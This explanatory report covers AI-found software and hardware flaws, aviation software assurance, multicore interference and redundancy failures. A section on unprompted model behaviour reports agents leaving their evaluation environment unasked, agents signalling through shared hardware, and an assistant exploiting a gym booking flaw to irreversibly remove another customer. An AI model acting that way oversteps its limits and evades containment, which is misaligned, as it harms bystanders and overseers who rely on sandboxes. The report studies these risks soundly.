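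Xu and colleagues found 39 measurements that nobody had reported before. These are new examples of a familiar kind of leak. Without using any channel from earlier iPhone research, an app that asked for no special permissions could identify with 95% accuracy which of 100 other apps was open. Most of the tests used old versions of Apple's software, though a smaller test on a recent version reached 82% with all the channels available. The study excluded attacks that need direct access to the processor's internal behaviour or its physical emissions.

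Chip designs are also written in code, which a model can read if the manufacturer provides it. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a method in which a language model searches a chip's design, one module at a time, for weaknesses listed in a standard catalogue. Ordinary design tools then check its findings. Because the method relies on a catalogue, it will mostly find kinds of flaw that people have already named.

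People are still finding new processor attacks. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* describes one by Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan. Some processors erase the data behind their predictions before running sensitive code. Trujillo and Yan found that an attacker can sometimes put false data back in the instant before the processor uses it. On one AMD chip, that window was only two instructions long. The attack read about five bytes per second, and each complete attempt took around 18 minutes.

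University researchers in the Netherlands and Italy published another Spectre attack, which TechRadar covered in *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*. Neither article mentions AI, although the researchers may well have used it for some of the work.

On this evidence, AI has a smaller advantage in hardware than in software, mainly because experiments are slow and chip designs are secret. These obstacles would not stop an AI that could run programs on the target chip for weeks, but they would greatly hinder one that had only a few minutes on an unfamiliar machine or that needed an antenna.

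### What models do when nobody asks

Nearly all the results so far come from researchers who chose a target and told a model to attack it. These results measure how well a model can do this when asked. A high score is little evidence of whether the model would use the same ability when its instructions don't call for it.

Tom's Hardware reported that in an October 2026 test, OpenAI's agents communicated through shared hardware when researchers asked them to, mostly with hints from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI hacking test left their evaluation environment without being asked, according to Lu and Bengio (2026) in *AI Safety*.

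The agents in July had the job of breaking into software, so the case is weaker evidence of how models behave when doing ordinary work. Lu and Bengio also describe an everyday example. An Australian man asked his AI assistant whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't.

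The gym's flaw was simple and took little skill to find, but the assistant did use behaviour that the gym had never offered its customers, and it did so to carry out a harmless request. The Linux study contains a milder example. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 of these gained root access through an unknown flaw instead of the one OpenAI had assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added a check.

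These incidents show that models sometimes use unintended behaviour unasked but, like the anecdotes in the previous section, they don't show how often. Even if a model is unwilling to exploit such behaviour on its own, people may still use it to do so. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery* notes that Google has confirmed the first case of an attacker weaponising a previously unknown flaw with an AI-developed exploit.

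### Patches, tests and delays

Defenders can use the same models. In the Linux study, agents wrote a patch for every flaw, and human researchers reviewed each patch before sending it to the kernel's developers. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes using Codex to look for differences between programs that implement the same communication protocol, much as the researchers who found GhostWrite compared chips. Engineers normally need weeks or months to write the code that connects such programs to a common test, but with Codex's help it took days.

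Models can also repair chip designs before manufacture. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) combines a language model with a model checker, a program that tests whether a design obeys stated rules in every state it can reach. Together they fixed up to 98% of bugs that affected one line of the design and 93% of those that affected several. The method requires someone to have written a rule that the bug breaks.

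Another approach is to make flaws harder to exploit. Recent Intel processors can keep a protected second copy of the addresses a program will return to, and stop the program if the two copies differ. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* describes running an existing Calif exploit for the FreeBSD operating system with this protection off and then on. With it on, the system halted at the first corrupted address, but the exploit was not written to get around the protection.

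Apple's M5 chips have a different safeguard, which labels small pieces of memory and checks the label at each use. Calif got past it with help from Mythos Preview, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI*.

Some flaws are fixed much faster than others. Ten days after the Linux run began, 61 of the 948 flaws had a patch in the main version of the kernel, another 43 had one on the way, and people were reporting or publicly discussing 299 more. TechRadar infers from this that some of the flaws weren't entirely new. If so, other people were finding the same flaws at about the same time, which helps get them fixed but suggests that attackers could find them too.

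Oracle released its Java fix on the day Calif published the details, earlier than planned because some information had leaked. But each company with its own version of Java releases fixes on its own schedule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. Calif's chief executive expects some systems to remain unpatched for another five to ten years. Organisations often have to test an update and shut systems down to install it, and the number of updates is growing. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws published by major organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

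Hardware takes even longer to repair. In February 2026, Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about their attack. AMD later released a patch for Linux, but Intel decided to take no further action because it thinks a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

People who run a sandbox for AI agents are better placed to protect themselves than most Java users. They can install a fix within hours, remove features that the agents don't need, and have the best available model attack the sandbox as a test before any agent goes in. The test protects them only from the flaws that the model finds, and it will work less well if the agent inside is more capable than that model.

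## How do safety-critical engineers limit unspecified behaviour by design?

Engineers who build flight controls, car brakes and shutdown systems for chemical plants try to avoid the complexity that makes browsers hard to defend. They keep the system small and predictable enough that they can specify almost everything it should do, then look for anything else it can do. Aviation has taken this approach furthest. Aviation's methods mainly guard against mistakes and equipment failures, and separate standards such as DO-326A cover deliberate attacks.

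### Restricted languages and fixed schedules

Engineers can avoid a language's undefined behaviour by not using the features that lead to it. MISRA C, a set of rules that a British car-industry group first published in 1998, takes this approach for C. One rule forbids undefined behaviour altogether, but no tool can detect every case, so other rules ban constructs that often cause trouble. For example, a function may not call itself, because each call uses more memory and the number of calls can be hard to predict. Programmers can break most of the rules if they record a reason.

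SPARK is a restricted version of the language Ada. C often lets the compiler choose which of two function calls runs first. In SPARK, the order doesn't matter because an ordinary function can't change anything outside itself.

The evidence for MISRA C is mixed. In 2008 Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen compared rule violations in an industrial project with the faults its developers had fixed. Only 9 of the 72 rules they studied had violations that predicted faulty lines better than chance. They also warned that rewriting harmless code to satisfy a rule can introduce new faults.

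Safety-critical programs usually reserve all their memory when they start, whereas ordinary programs request more as they run. Reserving memory in advance avoids later requests that might fail or take longer than expected. It also often removes the need for a list of free blocks, like the one that helped the attacker in Dullien's linked-list server example.

Avionics engineers also decide in advance when each program runs. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2021) explains that most aircraft computers that host several programs run them in turn on a fixed schedule and give each its own region of memory. A display program might get the first 20 milliseconds of every 100, whether or not it needs them. Engineers must then show that each program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on that hardware, fits its slot, whereas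 most other developers care only about average speed. Industrial controllers often have an even simpler schedule, in which they read the sensors, run the program once, set the outputs and start again.

Finally, engineers keep the code fixed while a system is in service. Maintenance staff load approved versions of flight software while the aircraft is on the ground, whereas many carmakers now send updates over the internet. Some industrial controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes. In 2017 attackers installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Somebody had left the switch in the position that allowed changes. The attackers also used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' own software, and staff discovered the attack only after the controllers shut the plant down.

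### Tracing every line to a requirement

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first version to 1981 and the current one, DO-178C, to 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance but doesn't require it, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

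Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed, which determines its level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 71 | Each condition's own effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Each outcome of every decision |
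| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No rule |
| E | None | 0 | No rule |

For levels A to C, developers must be able to trace the code to the requirements that justify it. A high-level requirement might be to warn the crew when cabin pressure falls too low. Low-level requirements then specify which sensor to read, how often to read it and what reading triggers the warning. Each piece of code must implement a low-level requirement, and each requirement must have tests. Developers can use these links to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

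Some code serves a legitimate purpose that the high-level requirements don't mention, such as smoothing a noisy sensor reading. Developers have to write this purpose down as a "derived requirement" and show it to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft.

### A small example of coverage testing

Under DO-178C, tests must come from the requirements and not from the code. While they run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, use this rule in one of their examples:

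`on_ground = weight_on_wheels or engine_off`

The computer decides that the aircraft is on the ground if there is weight on its wheels or its engine is off. One test is enough to run this line, which satisfies Level C. At Level B, the tests must produce both results. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which means showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests do this:

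| Test | Weight on wheels | Engine off | On the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 2 and 3 differ only in the engine. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy Level B, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten to include the engine condition.

MC/DC usually needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Across five pieces of Level A equipment, Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Trying all combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years.

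MC/DC can reveal mistakes even when every test passes. In another of the tutorial's examples, the output should be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer types B where A should be. Four tests based on the requirement all give the right answer. They would have fully covered the correct code but don't fully cover the faulty code, so the tester goes back to the requirement to find a missing test. If the tester tries A and C true with B false, the program gives the wrong answer.

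There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Researchers at MIT applied MC/DC to control software for the HETE-2 satellite and found important errors that functional tests had missed. The work took about 40% of their testing time. In a survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers thought MC/DC was difficult and far too expensive.

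MC/DC can't detect a bad requirement. If the engine failed in flight, the rule above would indicate that the aircraft was on the ground. All three tests would still pass, because the code implements the requirement exactly.

### Finding code that no requirement explains

Suppose a programmer leaves in a command that lets a technician overwrite any part of memory. No requirement mentions the command, so no test uses it, and the coverage report lists its lines as never run.

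The team can't fix the report by writing a test that simply runs those lines. A test based on the code tends to treat whatever the code does as correct. Instead, the team has to find out why the lines didn't run. Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible causes:

- The requirement exists, but nobody wrote a good enough test for it.
- The code is useful, but nobody wrote down the requirement.
- The code is dead, meaning that it has no purpose and the team should remove it.
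- The code is deliberately inactive, perhaps because it supports an option that this aircraft doesn't have. The team must then show that it can't run by accident.

This is one of the most direct methods for finding unspecified behaviour, but it finds only unexplained code, and code with a good explanation can still do unexpected things. Even if tests ran every line of Dullien's linked-list server and satisfied MC/DC, an attacker who flipped one bit could still steal the secret.

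Similarly, a test can run the line that adds 100 to x without using an x large enough to overflow. DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs. Developers run these tests on the compiled program, so they could discover that the compiler has deleted a safety check, but only if somebody thinks of the right input.

People can also game MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues mention an argument that operations on individual bits are just arithmetic and so don't need MC/DC. If regulators accepted this, a company could avoid the requirement by writing all its logic that way.

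### Hardware that engineers can't fully inspect

DO-254, published in 2000, applies the same levels and much the same approach to electronic hardware. It matters most for chips that an avionics company designs or configures itself, including FPGAs like the one Thompson used. A design counts as simple only if tests and analysis can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. The 8-bit adder from the first section would qualify as simple. For complex designs at Levels A and B, engineers need additional evidence, which they can get, for example, by checking that the tests have exercised every element of the design.

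Safety-critical engineers can't design unspecified behaviour out of a processor they have bought, because its maker keeps the design secret. Instead, they rely on its documentation, lists of known faults, its record in other products and their own tests. They could still easily miss an undocumented instruction like the ones Domas found.

However, an undocumented instruction has no effect unless a program contains it, and software tracing should keep it out. The two standards therefore support each other. An AI that can write and run its own programs removes much of this protection, because it can try instructions that no approved program would use.

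### Programs that slow each other down

A fixed schedule is easiest to guarantee when only one program runs at a time. A multicore processor runs several at once, and its cores usually share a cache, the connection to memory and the memory itself. If two programs need memory at the same moment, one has to wait, even if they exchange no data. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines an interference channel as any property of the platform that may cause programs to interfere with each other.

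The delays can be large. The 2016 dissertation *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* cites a test in which competition for the cache made tasks on a four-core processor take up to 40% longer to respond. VanderLeest and Thompson cite a carefully designed attack that slowed another program by a factor of 300. On one of their customers' eight-core systems, a test program that put a heavy load on the cache froze the entire operating system until they stopped it.

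Even a core's private cache may not be safe from interference. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) examines the four-core Raspberry Pi 4. On its processor, anything in a core's private cache must also be in the shared cache, so if another core pushes an item out of the shared cache, the private copy disappears too.

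To identify such channels, Khelassi and colleagues first build a model of the hardware from its documentation. They treat poorly documented parts, such as the graphics processor, as a single block that may compete for memory. Their method then calls for engineers to run small test programs together in different combinations, with each program using one path through the hardware. If two programs interfere when the model predicts they won't, the engineers correct the model. This narrows the model gap, though only for the combinations they try.

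The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on the problem in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022). Like DO-178C, it describes one acceptable method and isn't mandatory. The FAA published the American counterpart in 2024. At Levels A and B, developers who follow AMC 20-193 must identify the interference channels and verify that their countermeasures work. They must also show that the programs' combined demands don't exceed what the chip can supply, even in the worst case. If they can prove that the programs are strictly partitioned, they can test each one separately. Otherwise, they must use the real chip, with everything running, to test any programs that can still interfere with each other. The FAA prefers real chips to simulations because the mechanisms behind the interference are proprietary.

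The FAA also accepts that a chip may contain unintended functions, and suggests an independent "safety net" to detect and contain failures. Its guidance doesn't cover systems that move programs between cores during operation. It also doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, where one core runs several programs at once, because the FAA thinks neither regulators nor industry understand it well enough yet.

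VanderLeest and Thompson argue that nobody can prove they have found every interference channel, because processors can contain undocumented resources and there are too many possible combinations of activity to test. They suggest promising only that interference through the channels judged significant will stay within limits. Both work for Rapita, which sells tools for measuring interference, but their argument also limits what those tools can prove.

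A delay can stay within its limit and still carry information, as with Lampson's password checker. A program could send its neighbour a message by varying how much it slows the neighbour down. The aircraft would still be safe because every task would finish on time, but the same processor might not be good enough for an AI that is supposed to have only one output channel.

### One failure in a billion hours

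Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". EASA's definition, as reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), is that such a failure is not expected during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The usual target for each kind of catastrophic failure is at most one per billion flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the total is 90 million hours. At the target rate, the chance of a particular kind of catastrophic failure in that time is about 9%.

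Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps. This doesn't work for software, which fails when an input triggers a mistake in it. Testers would have to run one computer for about 114,000 years to observe a billion hours of operation. Certification therefore doesn't assign a failure rate to Level A software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the standard as a set of objectives for the development process, activities that can satisfy those objectives, and evidence that they have been met.

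Critics object that a careful process doesn't necessarily produce a safe product. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council argued that developers should provide direct evidence that the finished system has the properties people depend on.

One of the few direct comparisons gives the critics some support. In 2003 Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported on an analysis of C-130J transport aircraft software that had already been through certification. Level A software had no fewer errors than Level B software, although only about 1% of the errors affected safety. Under the version of DO-178 then in use, Level A added only MC/DC and more independent checking to the requirements for Level B. Programs in SPARK had far fewer errors than programs in C. However, different companies had written the programs for different purposes,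 so this was not a controlled experiment.

The accident record is much more favourable. Investigators have blamed few, if any, fatal airliner crashes on software departing from its requirements. DO-178 is not the only reason, because backup systems, pilots and the investigation of minor incidents also prevent crashes. But ordinary commercial software would very likely have done worse.

### Accidents in which the software obeys its requirements

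In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. To stop quickly, it needed its thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels that press the aircraft onto the runway. Both are dangerous in flight, so the software allowed them only when it detected signs of landing, such as weight on both main legs of the landing gear. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up, so the spoilers and reversers deployed about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died.

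The software had followed its requirements, and so had MCAS, the system on Boeing's 737 MAX that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous the system could be, and testing the code against its requirements would not have corrected that.

Traditional safety analysis often starts with a broken part and asks what could happen next. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, partly because many accidents don't start that way. The method has four steps:

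1. Decide which losses to prevent and what conditions could lead to them, such as an aircraft that can't stop before the end of the runway.
2. Draw a diagram of which people and machines control what, and what information they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
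4. Work out what could cause each dangerous case, including wrong information about the current situation.

In the Warsaw accident, the command to deploy the spoilers was missing because of a wrong indication that the aircraft was still flying. Analysts could have found this without assuming that anything was broken.

Leveson and John Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same causes and many more. They are promoting their own method, and finding more causes doesn't prove that STPA finds all of them. The result still depends on what the analysts put in the diagram and what they can imagine going wrong.

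Carmakers have a similar problem with driver assistance and self-driving systems. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, but a working camera can still mistake a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

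The unknown hazardous scenarios are the most difficult. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers hadn't considered pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

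Under ISO 21448, developers try to find such scenarios through varied road tests, simulations and reports from cars in use. They then improve the system or restrict where it can operate, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Road tests alone take a very long time. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. A major software update could make much of that evidence outdated.

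These arguments depend on how often a dangerous situation arises by chance. If a pattern of inputs causes a crash but occurs only once in ten billion hours, an aircraft can meet its safety target even if the flaw is never fixed. An attacker who knows the pattern can produce it on the first day. A very low accident rate is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand an AI that searches for its flaws.

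### Components that learn their behaviour

Tracing is of little use for a neural network, because training sets the weights from examples and nobody can say which requirement explains a given weight. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, adds that coverage testing is uninformative, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

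Regulators have responded by extending assurance to the data and the training, which EASA's guidance calls learning assurance. Developers must show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, test the network on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on inputs it hasn't seen. They must also check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. Both EASA and the FAA want to start with networks that stop learning before they enter service, in line with aviation's long-standing preference for fixed code. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at Levels A or B.

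The FAA has begun with individual cases. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computing power. It is a Level D system, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough for approval. This is about the easiest case possible, because a bad recommendation does little harm.

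General standards are taking longer. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aerospace standards, is writing one called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed it as still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version will cover only Levels C and D because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B.

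EASA also proposed its own specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that they were meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA (2026) then released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may not be present. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, including their training data.

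This work has revived the old disagreement about process and outcome. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a network and doesn't sufficiently address the finished product. It wants measurements of the installed network, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

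Such measurements would answer part of the critics' objection, but they depend on a definition of correct behaviour, which in the FAA's scheme comes from the data. If the data contain no snow-covered runways, nobody has specified how the network should respond to one, and the gap in the requirements is now in a collection of images instead of a written document.

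## Does redundancy contain the faults that get through?

Even careful development leaves some faults in a system, and a correct program can still fail if a stray particle flips a bit in its memory. Critical systems therefore have spare parts and extra checks to handle faults while they run. This redundancy works very well when faults occur at random and one at a time, but much less well when one cause affects every copy or when someone chooses which faults occur.

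### Correcting a flipped bit

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits alongside the data. A small version of the code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 protects four bits of data with three check bits. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The memory controller sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s:

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
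|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If one bit flips, every group that contains it will have an odd number of 1s, and those groups' numbers add up to the bit's position. For example, a flip in position 6 leaves groups 2 and 4 with an odd number of 1s, and 2 + 4 = 6. The controller then flips position 6 back.

This code fails when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, groups 2 and 4 are again odd, so the controller flips position 6 as well and leaves three bits wrong. Designers therefore add an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. One flip makes the total odd but two leave it even, so the controller can detect and report a double error. Server memory typically uses a larger code of this kind, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. It corrects any single flip in a word and detects any double flip.

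Errors can build up in data that no program reads for a long time. Many servers therefore scrub their memory, often about once a day, by reading every word and correcting any single flipped bit before a second bit flips in the same word.

### Watching, comparing and voting

A watchdog timer restarts a computer unless the program keeps resetting the timer, perhaps every 100 milliseconds. This deals with a program that has frozen, but not one that gives wrong answers and still resets the timer on time.

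Two processor cores in lockstep run the same instructions on the same data while a circuit compares their results. A difference shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the pair usually stops. Lockstep would probably have caught the core at Meta that miscalculated 1.1⁵³. It can't catch a mistake in the program, because both cores produce the same wrong result.

With three computers, a voter can accept the majority answer and keep the system running. Engineers can also make the computers different, so that they are less likely to share a flaw. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how Airbus did this on the A330 airliner. Its three primary flight-control computers have different hardware and software from its two secondary ones. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates how to move the control surfaces,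 and a monitor channel, which repeats the calculation. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels.

When the copies disagree, the system needs a safe response. In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways ran two different signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the programs' results differed. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the A330 hands control to another computer or falls back on simpler control rules with fewer automatic protections.

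### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three computers gives the right answer with probability r, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability r³, or if exactly two are right, with probability 3r²(1 − r). The reliability of the vote is therefore

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

For r = 0.99, this is 3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.970299 = 0.999702. A single computer fails 1% of the time, while the three together fail about 0.03% of the time, provided that the voter never fails. But if each computer is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often.

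Now suppose that 5% of each computer's failures have a common cause, such as a shared power supply or the same programming mistake, that makes all the computers fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability of a common-cause failure is 0.05%, and each computer fails by itself with probability 0.95%:

| System | Separate failures | Common cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
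| One computer | 0.95% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Three, majority vote | 0.027% | 0.05% | 0.077% |
| Five, majority vote | 0.0008% | 0.05% | 0.051% |

The common cause accounts for one failure in 20 with a single computer, but about two thirds of failures with three, because adding two computers nearly eliminates the separate failures without reducing the common-cause ones. The same pattern holds with more reliable computers. If each computer fails once in 10,000 times and 5% of its failures have a common cause, that cause accounts for over 99% of the failures of a three-computer system.

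### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Three computers running the same program share all its mistakes. N-version programming is meant to avoid this: several teams write the program separately from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Its advocates hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, and some engineers calculated reliability as if the failures were independent.

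Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

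The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing in just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 if the failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but gives wrong results when the computer rounds numbers. Several forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They didn't blame the specification, which another team had already used and corrected.

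Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while the average group of three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed about once, so the formula overstated the improvement by a factor of roughly 40.

Nearly five years after first publishing their results, they wrote this reply to criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. The critics said that the student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

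Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. The UCLA team had published no failure rates. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team had since repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence.

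The critics reasonably objected that the 1986 experiment used students and small programs, the longest of which had 1,004 lines. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, but nobody in the dispute had evidence that they do. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify the independence assumption for a system allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, because the joint failures that matter are far too rare to observe.

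The objection that several versions cost several times as much has weakened. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again because language models write programs so cheaply. But versions from one model may well share more mistakes than the students' versions did, and models from different companies learn from much of the same public code.

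### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up shortly after lift-off on its first flight. It had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup while the other was active. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a routine that aligned these units before launch. The routine had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had once been helpful on Ariane 4.

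The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. Such a conversion has undefined behaviour in C, but the software was written in Ada, which reported an error. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error so that the other unit could take over.

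The backup failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The engineers had designed the shutdown rule for random hardware failures, which seldom affect two units at once. Here the rule disabled two healthy units, and redundancy did not help because the second unit was an exact copy of the first.

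The engineers knew that seven variables could cause this type of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They thought those three had physical limits or a wide safety margin, but nobody checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. The full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units.

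A backup with different software might have saved the rocket if its programmers had protected the right variable. But they would have worked from the same specification, which did not include the rocket's trajectory. The board recommended, among other things, that sensors never stop sending their best estimates.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

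Three units on the aircraft supplied data such as airspeed and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down. Two minutes before the accident, one unit started sending brief, wildly wrong values marked as valid. The ATSB found that the unit was sometimes attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another.

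For most measurements, the flight computers used the middle of the three values, so a single faulty unit could do little harm. This wouldn't work for angle of attack because two of the three sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both might be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. Airbus had avoided that common cause with a more complicated method:

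1. Normally, the computers averaged sensors 1 and 2.
2. If either one differed too much from the middle of the three values, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then accepted the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 without first comparing them with the third.
4. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

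A single short spike had no effect, but if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, step 3 let it through. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with a false reading of 50.6° and a correct one of 2.3°, which average about 26°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

Redundancy did filter out almost all the other spikes. During the dive, a monitor channel detected a mismatch because it had sampled the data at a slightly different time from its command channel. Control passed to other computers, but the primary computers all used the same method, and the nose dropped again 2 minutes and 41 seconds later. The system then switched to simpler rules that removed part of the stall protection. Having different teams write the command and monitor software couldn't help, because the flaw was in the specification they shared.

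Airbus told the ATSB that it had assumed the method could cope with any problem in a single unit. The ATSB found no record of this assumption. It also found that a redesign to fix an earlier problem had introduced the flaw. The flaw was known to have caused only one failure in 28 million flight hours, so the aircraft still met the certification target for failures of that severity.

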